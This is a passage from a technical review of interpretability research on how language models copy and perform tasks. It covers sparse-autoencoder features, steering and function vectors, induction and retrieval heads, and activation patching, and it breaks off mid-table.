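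If a copying feature helps later attention heads find the word to copy, its effects across prompts should stay fairly similar until those heads move the word to the last token, and then diverge according to the answer. If the effects instead diverge gradually through all the layers, that would better fit a feature that is part of more general machinery.

The choice of layer may partly explain why rays are rare. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* examined 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B. In early layers, features mostly reflected the words that activated them, and in the last third of the model they mostly promoted particular words in the output. Features in the middle layers did little of either. Some features close to the output have very regular effects. Sun and colleagues describe one at layer 25 for which 98 of the 100 most affected tokens start with R. A feature like that would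 be a good candidate for a ray.

A stable effect is useful for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to push its output towards some topic or behaviour. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports that choosing features by how strongly they promote their own characteristic words raised the steering score at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B from 0.29 to 0.55. Asking for the topic in the prompt scored 1.08. Duan found that a feature's statistics can also help predict, before steering, how consistent its effects will be, but the predictions were weakest in Gemma-2-2B.

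Steering vectors that come from examples rather than from an SAE have similar problems. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied vectors for 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Each vector was the average difference between activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. The more closely the individual differences agreed in direction, the more reliably the vector worked. This agreement resembles the ray score, but it is measured inside the model rather than at the output. In an earlier paper by Braun and four colleagues, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering vectors shifted the model towards the intended behaviour on average, but between 29 and 43 per cent of individual examples moved the other way.

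A feature's effect can also change with the strength of the intervention. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered with features that seemed to represent an AI's disclaimers about itself, judging by the texts on which they were most active. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, steering against one of these features replaced the disclaimer with text written as a collective "we". In a small Qwen model, steering with another at medium strength produced contemplative, philosophical text, though it was often degraded. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared completely. FEGA tests only one change per prompt, reducing the feature from its natural strength to zero. Natural strengths differ between prompts, so some of the variation in direction could come from strength alone.

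Hoang and colleagues infer that fixed steering vectors may be insufficient to control copying and similar operations. Their results suggest that adding or removing one of these features won't reliably promote a particular word. But a fixed direction could start the copying if the prompt supplies the word. Its effects on the logits would then vary across prompts as much as the toy copier's do. Task vectors, which make a model do a task without examples, are fixed directions that work in much this way.

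## Adding features to a prompt: evidence from task vectors

Hoang and colleagues only remove features, which shows what the model loses without them. Researchers can test whether a feature can trigger a task by adding it to a prompt that contains no examples. In 2023, two groups independently found vectors that pass this test. One group called them function vectors and the other called them task vectors.

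### One vector in place of the examples

In the simplest version of their experiment, Todd, Li and colleagues (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023) gave GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, prompts with examples of antonyms. They averaged the activations at the last token across these prompts, then added the average to the activation for a new word given without examples. When they did this at layer 12, the model gave the right antonym 24.3 per cent of the time.

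To see why averaging helps, suppose that the activation on prompt $c$ is the sum of a part $t$ that all the antonym prompts share and a part $u^{(c)}$ that depends on the particular words. The average over $n$ prompts is

$$\bar h = t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_c u^{(c)}.$$

If the word-specific parts are unrelated and about equally long, their average is only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as long as each part. With 100 prompts, that is a tenth, so averaging leaves mostly $t$. But $t$ contains everything the prompts have in common, including their format and length, and the 90 per cent rule can likewise select features for any of these.

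Todd and colleagues therefore looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. They recorded each head's average output on normal prompts. They then gave the model prompts with the examples' answers shuffled, so the examples no longer showed a consistent task. On these prompts they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the normal prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They kept the ten most effective of GPT-J's 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task's normal prompts.

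Across six tasks, adding this vector at layer 9 raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when it has ten examples. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', with various words in place of x, it produced the right antonym 0.3 per cent of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7 per cent with it. The vector therefore encodes more than the question-and-answer format it came from.

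In the same test at layer 9, adding the average of the whole activation gave an accuracy of 9.5 per cent. Selecting heads by their effect worked much better than using everything the prompts had in common. Part of the reason may be that adding one whole activation to another disturbs the model, since Hendel, Geva and Globerson had more success replacing the activation in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023).

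Their prompts use arrows, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". To get a task vector that doesn't depend on "Corn", they ended the prompt with a different word, such as "Plum", and saved the activation at the last arrow after a middle layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's activation at that layer with the saved one. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this preserved about 80 to 90 per cent of the models' accuracy with examples. Without examples or a task vector, the models reached only 10 to 20 per cent of that accuracy.

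### What later work has changed

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained task vectors directly and got higher accuracy than with vectors extracted from the model. The trained vectors also work at any layer, whereas Todd and colleagues' function vectors had almost no effect in late layers. Todd and colleagues had taken this as evidence that function vectors trigger nonlinear computation in the middle of the model. Yang, Cho and colleagues found instead that the model transforms task vectors in a largely linear way. It rotates vectors added in early layers towards directions that raise the logits of relevant answers, and mostly rescales those added in later layers.

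*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector forms as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. In the small transformers studied in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), one attention head averages information from across the whole sequence, which is a simple way to form such a sum. The resulting vectors encode the probability of each possible task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) builds function vectors for GPT-2 from the difference between each head's output on a task and its usual output, instead of from the raw output.

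*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors and task vectors behaved similarly, and that both were effective mostly when taken from the colon just before an answer. The researchers could not use function vectors to induce tasks without examples in Google's Gemma 3 models.

### Breaking a task vector into features

A task vector is a whole activation or a sum of head outputs, so it could contain many SAE features. Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for the ones that trigger the task. They worked mainly with Gemma-1 2B, averaging the activations at the arrows after layer 12 of 18.

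Running the SAE directly on this average produced mostly features that were irrelevant to the task, and the reconstruction induced the task less well than the original vector did. An SAE is trained to reconstruct individual activations, and an average of many activations is unlike its training data.

Their solution, task vector cleaning, starts from this poor reconstruction and adjusts the features' strengths $\theta$. At each step, it adds the combined features to prompts without examples and measures the loss, which is low when the model gives the right answers a high probability. It then changes the strengths to reduce

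$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|.$$

The second term pushes the strengths of unhelpful features to zero. In Gemma-1 2B, cleaning removed about 70 per cent of the active features while preserving or improving the vector's effect. An earlier report, *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, describes cutting the number of features from about 100 to about 10.

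The surviving features include the task-execution features, which are most active just before an answer. Kharlapenko and colleagues added these features one at a time to prompts without examples. Most improved performance on only one task, but some improved several related tasks, such as translation tasks. Several translation tasks share a general feature for switching from English to a foreign language, so the researchers infer that another feature must specify which language.

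These results are better evidence that the features are specific to their tasks than that their effects are strong. The researchers measured the reduction in loss, which can be large even if the right answer doesn't become the top prediction. Their main chart also sets weak effects to zero and rescales effects within each task, so the best feature for a task gets the highest score even if its effect is small. Without this processing, they still found that each task vector generally contains a few features with a strong effect on its own task, while the rest have weaker and less specific effects.

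A feature could also reduce the loss without triggering the operation, by making a whole class of answers more likely. If the task is to name capitals, for example, raising the logits of all capitals helps, and the model may then pick the right one from its knowledge of the country. Todd and colleagues tested how far this explains their function vectors. They identified the 100 words that each vector most directly promotes and constructed a new vector that promotes the same words to the same degree. With the new vectors, accuracy fell from 83.2 to 58.1 per cent for capitals and from 48.2 to 4.8 per cent for antonyms. A similar control for the task-execution features would show which of them do more than promote a class of words.

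### From detecting a task to executing it

Kharlapenko and colleagues traced the task-execution features back to task-detection features, which become active on the answers in the examples. Cleaning worked best for the detection features at layer 11, one layer earlier than for the execution features. To test the detection features, the researchers put a fake example in the prompt and strengthened the feature on its answer. This improved performance on the feature's own task and sometimes on similar ones.

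Removing the detection features weakened the execution features even when the researchers held the attention patterns fixed, so that only the information the heads moved could change. The effect was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning "go" into "going". The detection features therefore seem to change the content that attention heads move to the arrow. Later MLPs also process this content.

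To see how much of the model a task needs, Kharlapenko and colleagues selected sets of nodes, where a node is a feature at one type of token, such as the arrows. They measured how well a set $C$ preserves performance by its faithfulness,

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is performance, $M$ is the full set of nodes and $\varnothing$ is the empty set. A score of 1 means that the selected nodes alone perform as well as the full model. In layers 10 to 17, 500 nodes were enough for an average score of 0.6. When the researchers restricted the removals to layers 11 and 12, they needed only about 10 to 60.

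They also removed the most important nodes for one task until its score fell to 0.3, then tested the other tasks. The removal mostly harmed only the original task, except when tasks were closely related, such as different kinds of translation. Hoang and colleagues' removal experiments lack this test of specificity, though the test here used different features, different tasks and a different model.

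Subtracting features gave less specific results than adding them. On prompts with 32 examples, Kharlapenko and colleagues subtracted one feature at a time at the arrows, strongly enough to reduce accuracy on at least one task by 10 percentage points. Features that weren't specific to any task also reduced accuracy substantially. The model can fail in many ways because it needs many things to answer correctly, but few features will make it translate a word when nothing in the prompt indicates that it should.

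### Selecting by cause or by activity

Hoang and colleagues start from activity on correct answers, whereas Kharlapenko and colleagues start from a vector that already makes the model do the task, and keep the features that produce this effect. A feature that marks a colon can easily pass the 90 per cent rule but is unlikely to make the model translate into Spanish.

Selecting features by their causal effect also has a weakness, because a feature that can trigger a task may not be what normally triggers it. For Gemma-2-2B, the model Hoang and colleagues use, Kharlapenko and colleagues tried strengths from 30 to 300 and chose a separate one for each feature. At an unnaturally high strength, a feature could affect later layers in ways it normally doesn't. However, the removal experiments show that the model does rely on some task-specific features on normal prompts.

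The two methods could select some of the same features, because a task-execution feature that is active just before every correct answer would pass the 90 per cent rule. But task vectors worked best at layer 16 in Gemma-2-2B, while Hoang and colleagues studied layer 12. If detection and execution happen in successive layers, as they do in Gemma-1 2B, some execution features may not yet be active at layer 12. Running task vector cleaning at both layers on Hoang and colleagues' four tasks would show how many of the features they studied are triggers.

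In "Features & In-context learning", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) compare the features that are active on English and French versions of the same paragraphs. The features overlap more for the last sentences than for the first, which Jermyn and Gurnee take as preliminary evidence that the model builds a richer understanding as it reads. The note is about how features represent the meaning of a text, and it includes no findings on how they represent a task set by examples.

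### A fixed trigger with varying effects

Task vectors seem at first to conflict with the FEGA results, because one fixed vector can make a model translate many different words, while pointer-like features almost never push the output in one stable direction.

The conflict disappears once we distinguish the vector from its effect on the logits. A vector that triggers translation into German should raise the logit of "Apfel" after "apple" and of "Stuhl" after "chair", because later layers combine it with a different English word each time.

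For some tasks, the effect of a function vector must depend on the input word. Todd and colleagues use antonyms to show that a function vector can't be a simple offset between word vectors. If adding $v$ to "big" gave "small", and adding $v$ to "small" gave "big", then adding $v$ twice to "big" would give "big" again, so $v$ would have to be zero.

A similar argument applies to logits. Suppose that without examples, the model tends to repeat the word it has just read. After "big", the logit of "big" is 2 higher than that of "small", and after "small", the logit of "small" is 2 higher. A fixed change that raises "small" by 3 relative to "big" corrects the answer to the first prompt, but on the second it increases the wrong word's lead from 2 to 5. Making the change larger or smaller on some prompts wouldn't help, since it would still favour the same word. A vector that corrects both answers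 therefore can't have a ray score of 1.

This is also compatible with Yang, Cho and colleagues' finding that the effects of task vectors are largely linear. For a given prompt $c$, the effect on the logits could be $A_c v$, where the matrix $A_c$ describes the rest of the model's processing. Doubling $v$ would then double the effect. But $A_c$ depends on the other words in the prompt, so the same $v$ can promote different answers in different prompts.

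A trigger can nevertheless have a high ray score if it also promotes a class of answers. Suppose a vector for naming capitals raises the logits of 100 capitals by 1 and that of the right one by another 5. For two prompts with different answers, the similarity between the effects is

$$\frac{98 + 6 + 6}{99 + 36} = \frac{110}{135} \approx 0.81,$$

which is just enough for FEGA to call the vector a directed ray. If the vector raised only the right answer, the similarity would be 0, although it would be just as useful for answering correctly. The ray score therefore doesn't show how good a trigger a vector is.

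None of Hoang and colleagues' 57 entries for translation features is a ray. This suggests that these features don't consistently promote German words, but they could still trigger translation. If the prompt families have different target languages, a feature for German alone would also fail the 90 per cent rule, while a general translation feature like the one Kharlapenko and colleagues found could pass it.

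Hoang and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether their features can trigger copying or translation. To find out, they would have to add the features to prompts where the model isn't already doing the task. Task vectors show that such triggers exist, but these features may not be among them.

### Has a vector made a model copy?

The studies cover different tasks, and they mean different things by copying.

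| Study | Tasks | Copying tasks | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | More than 40, including antonyms, capitals, grammar and English to French | First or last word of a list | Add a vector |
| Hendel and colleagues | 18, including facts, grammar, letters and translation between English and French or Spanish | First or last letter of a list | Replace an activation |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | 23, including facts, grammar and translation between English and French, Spanish or Italian | First, second or last of four items | Add or subtract features |
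| Hoang and colleagues | Copying, lookup, rule completion and translation | The word that followed a repeated string | Remove features |

Vectors can make a model copy an item from a list. The table below gives Hendel and colleagues' percentages of correct answers for lists of letters such as "a,b,c →".

| Model | First letter, no vector | Last letter, no vector | Last letter, with vector | Last letter, with examples |
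|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 87 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA 13B | 77 | 7 | 70 | 92 |
| LLaMA 30B | 96 | 2 | 64 | 96 |
| GPT-J 6B | 30 | 24 | 64 | 100 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 69 | 6 | 98 | 100 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 43 | 8 | 60 | 98 |
| Pythia 12B | 53 | 9 | 98 | 100 |

Without a vector, LLaMA 7B usually gives the first letter, but with the vector for "last" it always gives the last one. The vector comes from prompts with other lists, so it can't contain the right letter for each new list. Replacing the arrow's activation also erases any information about the new list already stored there. Later layers must therefore fetch the letter from the list itself, and the vector determines which letter they fetch.

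Changing the vector changes which item the model takes from the same text, which is close to what one would expect of a stored reference. But the last letter comes directly before the arrow, so the vector might only make the model repeat the previous token. A vector that reliably selected the second of four items would be better evidence. Kharlapenko and colleagues include this task, but the changes in loss don't show how often the model picks the right item.

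Hendel and colleagues also gave a model examples of choosing the last letter, then inserted the vector for choosing the first. The model gave the first letter 78 per cent of the time. Many of the models choose the first letter by default, so the vector might have produced this result just by erasing the signal for "last". This makes the result weaker evidence that the vector added the new task.

Todd and colleagues found that how a model chooses an item can be partly separate from what it does with that item. They took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, subtracted the vector for copying the first item and added the one for copying the last. GPT-J then named the capital of the last country 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a function vector taken directly from that task and 32 per cent when given ten examples. The method failed for other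 tasks. A vector built the same way for giving the antonym of the last word produced the right answer only 7 per cent of the time.

None of these studies used a vector to make a model continue a repeated string of random words, which is what Hoang and colleagues mean by copying. Kharlapenko and colleagues designed their performance measure to reduce the influence of copying, because prompts with many examples are repetitive and copying circuits would otherwise have obscured the features for the task itself.

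The usual test would be difficult to apply to this kind of copying, because the model has nothing to continue if the prompt contains no repeated string, and it already copies almost perfectly if the string is long. One-word patterns would be more useful, since the instruction-tuned Llama model that Niu and colleagues tested often failed to continue them. Researchers could average the activations at the end of long patterns and add the result at the end of one-word patterns. If accuracy rose for new words, the vector would be a trigger for copying, since it couldn't contain the word to copy. They could then try the same with Hoang and colleagues' copying features in Gemma-2-2B, if that model also makes mistakes on short patterns.

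## Attention heads that copy

The task-vector studies did not test the copying of repeated strings, but since 2021 researchers have studied the attention heads that do it. Their work shows which parts of the operation change from prompt to prompt and which stay the same. These findings limit what a feature that is active on every copying prompt could be doing.

### The induction circuit

Suppose a model is given the text "berry enlarged takes berry" and should predict "enlarged" next. A head that matched the second "berry" with the first would copy "berry" rather than the word after it. Two heads in different layers work together to copy "enlarged" instead.

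In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and writes that word's identity into the current position's residual stream. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) explains that this attention pattern can depend on position alone. When "berry" appears a second time, an induction head in a later layer forms a query from it. The query matches the key at "enlarged", where the residual stream also records that the previous word was "berry". The head attends to that position and copies "enlarged" to the output, which raises the logit for "enlarged".

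| Position | Contents after the previous-token head | Role in the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "berry" | None |
| 2 | "enlarged", preceded by "berry" | Holds the payload and its address |
| 3 | "takes", preceded by "enlarged" | None, since its key doesn't match |
| 4 | "berry", preceded by "takes" | Supplies the pointer |

The address is the record "preceded by 'berry'", and the payload is "enlarged". The pointer is the word "berry" at the last position. As in a lookback, the pointer and the address are two copies of the same information. This is a pointer in the strict sense, because replacing "berry" with "enlarged" in the query should make the head fetch "takes" from the same text.

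The copying operation is in the heads' weights, which are the same for every prompt. The activations at these four positions hold only the words of this prompt and their order, and nothing in them represents copying as such. An SAE breaks down only activations, so the circuit could copy correctly on thousands of prompts without any feature that is active on all of them.

### The early claims and their revision

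Researchers at Anthropic first described this circuit in models with two layers and no MLPs. A follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. It rated its evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but moderate and correlational for large ones.

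Later work has narrowed the claim. According to Feucht and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt argue in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) that learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on the heads that produce function vectors, which they treat as distinct from induction heads, although the two are correlated. Both claims could be partly right, since predicting the 500th token is a different test from learning a task.

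Copying may not depend on attention alone either. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from small open models and measured how much worse they copied. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, this lowered the copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Removing an MLP also disturbs the model more, since an MLP is much larger than one head, but the result does show that the head depends on the rest of the model being intact. Barez and colleagues likewise describe the two heads as sufficient in a two-layer model and the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

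Induction heads differ in how much repetition they need. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared two heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model. They measured each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the token that should come next if the text repeats. One head scored about 0.7 even when only one token matched. The other scored below 0.3 with one matching token and above 0.7 with longer matches. In natural text with a longer match, changing the earlier of the last two matching tokens reduced the second head's score from 0.55 to 0.05, while the first head still scored 0.43.

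This could explain why the Pythia and Llama models studied by Niu and colleagues copied less reliably after one-word patterns and when random words interrupted the pattern. In both cases, the last word still matches, but heads that need a longer match would contribute little. This explanation is untested in those models. The difference also affects which heads count as induction heads. *What Survives the Reset* and *Copy-Paste Language Models* both require a score above 0.3, which the second head reaches only with longer matches.

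In larger models, the match can involve more than the word itself. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". They expressed each attention score as a sum over pairs of SAE features, one at the query position $t$ and one at the key position $s$:

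$$q_t \cdot k_s = \sum_{i,j} z_i^{(t)} z_j^{(s)}\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights, so each term shows how much one pair of features adds to the score.

The researchers found both steps of the circuit. Some heads moved "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", where a feature for "last token was Aunt" became active. These heads also responded to content, matching first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." Other heads then attended from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because "Sally" was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model predicted generic aunt names. This required intervening on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When the researchers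 held the other heads' attention fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a head in the same model that matches by rhyme. In a poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", and promotes a line break. It matches on the vowel sound but copies in the same way as a literal induction head, so an address can be quite abstract even when the payload is an exact token.

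### Copying tokens and copying words

Some heads copy a word's meaning rather than its exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues looked for both kinds of copying in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Pythia.

To find heads that copy whole words, they used words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and "w". In a corrupted version, other random tokens replace the entire first half, so there is nothing to copy. The researchers took one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" and patched it into the corrupted run. The head's score is the average change in the probability of the word's second token $c_2$:

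$$\text{score} = \text{mean}\big[P(c_2 \mid \text{head patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\big].$$

The next token after the patched position is "w", and the one after that is "ax". If a head makes "ax" more likely, it has probably moved information about the whole word. To find token-level heads, the researchers used only random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

The two scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated in every model, so few heads do both jobs well. When the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token-level heads attend to "window", while concept-level heads attend to "ane", where the model has processed the complete word. Single heads have tiny effects. The best concept-level head in Llama 2 raised the probability of the second token by about 0.1 percentage points. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but the evidence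 that the heads matter comes from removing many of them together.

The researchers removed heads by replacing their outputs with their averages on ordinary documents. The models had to complete lists of ten words by copying them, translating them into English or giving synonyms or antonyms. In Llama 2, removing concept-level heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not literal copying. Removing token-level heads destroyed copying of random tokens and left the other tasks largely intact. Copying a list of English words still worked after either removal, presumably because either set of heads can do it.

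The researchers also asked the models to repeat whole sentences. With 32 token-level heads removed, Llama 2 turned "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" into "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama 3, given a Python loop, wrote shorter code that did the same thing. These are individual examples, and the researchers chose to remove 32 heads because removing more could stop the copying altogether. Still, the examples fit the list results well, since the models kept much of the meaning and lost the exact wording.

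The separation is weaker in some models. In Pythia, removing token-level heads also hurt performance on translation, synonym and antonym tasks. In OLMo 2, removing concept-level heads made the model worse at copying random tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on far less text than the other models.

The concept-level heads appear to carry content rather than a reference to it. The researchers took the outputs of 80 such heads while Llama 2 was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt for translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. In Hoang and colleagues' translation task, "apple" and "into German" could similarly reach the last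 token through different heads. The division isn't strict, because in both Llama models the top concept-level head was also the top function-vector head.

The English lists are also relevant to the copying task of Hoang and colleagues, whose prompts are strings of ordinary words in random order. If Gemma-2-2B can copy such words by either route, removing features that serve only one may do little harm. This could be one reason removing the five ReLU features lowered copying accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points.

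### The heads at work change from token to token

Other research classifies heads by what they fetch, regardless of how they find the position. According to *DySCO* (2026), a retrieval head was originally defined as one that attends strongly to an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to write. Fewer than 5 per cent of heads typically do this, and researchers have often treated them as a fixed set for each model.

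Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, checked which heads retrieve information from the prompt at each generation step. They hid a short piece of information in a long, irrelevant text and had five models retrieve it. A head counted as retrieving at a step if its highest attention weight fell on a token in the hidden passage and the model then wrote that token. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, an average of about 13 heads met this condition at each step, and 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met it at least once during the experiment.

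The overlap between the heads at consecutive steps, measured as intersection over union, was only 0.28. With 13 heads at each step, about six would carry over. Some of this turnover may come from the all-or-nothing criterion, since a slight shift in attention can change which token has the highest weight.

Lin and colleagues also compared the heads that retrieve at each step with fixed lists of the heads that retrieve most often. The overlap was 0.35 for a list of 20 and 0.12 for a list of 100. If all 13 heads at a step were among the 100, the ratio would be only 0.13, because the other 87 heads on the list lower it. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 12 of the 13 are on the longer list. So the retrieving heads change from token to token, but they mostly come from about a tenth of the model's heads. Lin and colleagues conclude instead that even a longer list misses most of the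 changing heads, which their overlap figures contradict.

A short list of "copying heads" does not reliably predict which heads will copy a particular token. Lin and colleagues found that disabling the heads that were retrieving at each step damaged answers far more than disabling the same average number of heads from a fixed ranking. Experiments that disable a fixed list of heads may therefore underestimate how much a model depends on attention for copying.

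The heads on such a list may also do other things. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten SAE features most associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90 per cent of the heads have several roles. One head, for example, both copies digits and completes web addresses.

### Features for a single copied word

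Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on the outputs of attention layers rather than on the residual stream. In a two-layer model, they found a feature they call "'board' is next by induction". If "board" has followed "black" earlier in a text, the feature activates at the next "black".

In a repeated string of random tokens, the feature was active only where "board" came next, so it isn't a general signal for repetition. It also doesn't signal every confident prediction of "board", because it was inactive after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk" when "board" hadn't appeared earlier. It became active when the researchers added an earlier "chalk board". One induction head accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in the feature's activity. The feature directly raises the logit of "board", and 82 per cent of the harm from removing it occurred where "board" was the correct next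 token.

The researchers then looked for similar features by selecting those that came mainly from the same head. Of 586 candidates, 450 passed an automatic test for induction on their own token, compared with 3 of 500 control features. The candidates made up about 5 per cent of the SAE's active dictionary.

These results suggest an alternative account of Hoang and colleagues' copying task. A different feature may carry each copied word, one for "enlarged" and another for "dispute". With 10,000 equally likely answers, a feature for "enlarged" would be active on about 5 of the 50,000 prompts, but the selection rule requires a feature to be active on 45,000. The rule would therefore exclude every feature that carried a copied word, and the four or five features that passed would do something else. The excluded features might also have the stable effects that FEGA rarely found, since a feature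 that always promotes "board" should get a high ray score.

However, the division into separate words may come partly from the SAE. A head's output can vary in many dimensions, up to 128 in the largest Pythia model that Yin and Steinhardt studied, so one head can write many different words. An SAE feature has only one direction. Luger and colleagues point out that such methods therefore split copying into many features, when it might be better to treat it as a single behaviour. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary results that support this view in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a different kind of dictionary, which also learns which heads move each feature, and often found several induction features with almost the same mixture of heads.

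Both descriptions can be true, because the weights can implement one operation while many features represent the words it copies. Neither requires a feature that is active on every copying prompt.

### What a constant feature could contribute

If a feature at the last token adds the same amount to the attention score of every position, it has no effect on attention. For example, softmax gives the same weights for scores of 6, 3 and 3 as for 4, 1 and 1. The feature can direct attention to one position only if the key there differs from the others.

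When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, a feature at the end of the prompt signals that an answer is due and matches a "correct answer" feature on one of the options. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "correct answer" feature on one option and adding it to another. The feature at the end can be the same for every question because earlier processing has already marked the right option.

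This solution doesn't work for copying a random string. When the model processes the first "enlarged", it can't predict that the words before it will be repeated, and later tokens can't change what is stored there, so the model can't mark that position as the one to copy. Unless the answer is always in the same place in the prompt, the model has to find it using words such as "berry", which differ between prompts.

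A constant feature could still control whether copying happens. When heads have nothing to fetch, they often attend to an unimportant token at the start of the text. Suppose this token has an attention score of 5, the matching position has a score of 4, and all other positions have negligible weight. The match then gets 27 per cent of the attention. If a constant feature lowers the first token's score to 2, the match gets 88 per cent. The feature would strongly affect copying without encoding anything about the word to copy. This example is hypothetical, and researchers have not observed such a trigger in Gemma-2-2B.

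The studies of heads can't show whether Hoang and colleagues' features work like this. Their SAEs cover the residual stream after layer 12. If the relevant induction heads come before that point, the copied word may already have reached the last token, and the selected features may be helping to turn it into a prediction. If the heads come later, the features could influence where those heads attend. Jermyn and colleagues note that SAEs trained on attention outputs don't explain how attention patterns form, so those SAEs don't resolve the question.

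Applying Kamath and colleagues' decomposition to Gemma-2-2B would be more informative. Researchers could calculate how much each of the four or five copying features adds to the scores of the correct position and competing positions in every head after layer 12. A feature that raised the correct position's score above the others would help find the word. A feature that only lowered the first token's score would be a trigger. If a feature had no effect on any head's attention, its contribution to copying would have to come through the MLPs or a more direct effect on the output.

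## Transplanting activations: evidence for stored references

To answer a question from its prompt, a model has to work out which item it needs and then retrieve it. If the model stores a reference to the item and follows it later, the last token should hold that reference at some layers before it holds the answer. Activation patching can reveal this stage, but only if the researcher chooses the two prompts carefully.

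### Telling a reference from its content

Suppose one prompt reads "The red box holds a coin, the blue box a key and the green box a ring. The red box holds a", so the answer is "coin". Another reads "The green box holds a stamp, the red box a pen and the blue box a shell. The blue box holds a", so the answer is "shell". We save the activation at the last token of the shell prompt and insert it at the same layer while the model processes the coin prompt. The model's new answer depends on what the activation carried.

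| What the transplant moves | Answer to the coin prompt |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | coin |
| The content already retrieved | shell |
| A reference to the third item | ring |
| The question about the blue box | key |

An output of "ring" would suggest a stored reference. It is not the correct answer to either prompt, and the word doesn't appear in the shell prompt. To produce it, the model has to take a position in the list from one prompt and look up the item at that position in the other.

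Many pairs of prompts can't give such a result. If the two prompts differed only in what the red box held, moving the reference would change nothing, and the experiment could locate only the content. The example also assumes that a reference specifies a place in the list, but *Mixing Mechanisms* finds that models also retrieve items by name and by a code for the item itself.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that models tag the things a prompt mentions. In one of their prompts, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. The model can't have learned in training who lives where, so its activations must record which name goes with which country. On their account, the model gives each pair an abstract tag, called a binding ID, and stores it with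 both the name and the country. To answer the question about Bob, it looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

They also proposed that the model simply adds the tag to the rest of the activation. For a name $e$ and a country $a$ in the $k$-th pair, the activations would be

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

where $f_E$ and $f_A$ represent the name and the country, and $b_E$ and $b_A$ represent the tag. To isolate the tags, Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples to estimate the average difference between the activations at the second country and at the first. The particular countries average out, which leaves $b_A(2) - b_A(1)$. Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap the two tags and leave the countries alone. They did the same for the names.

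The table shows how often a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters still gave the answer that fits the text, in per cent.

| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
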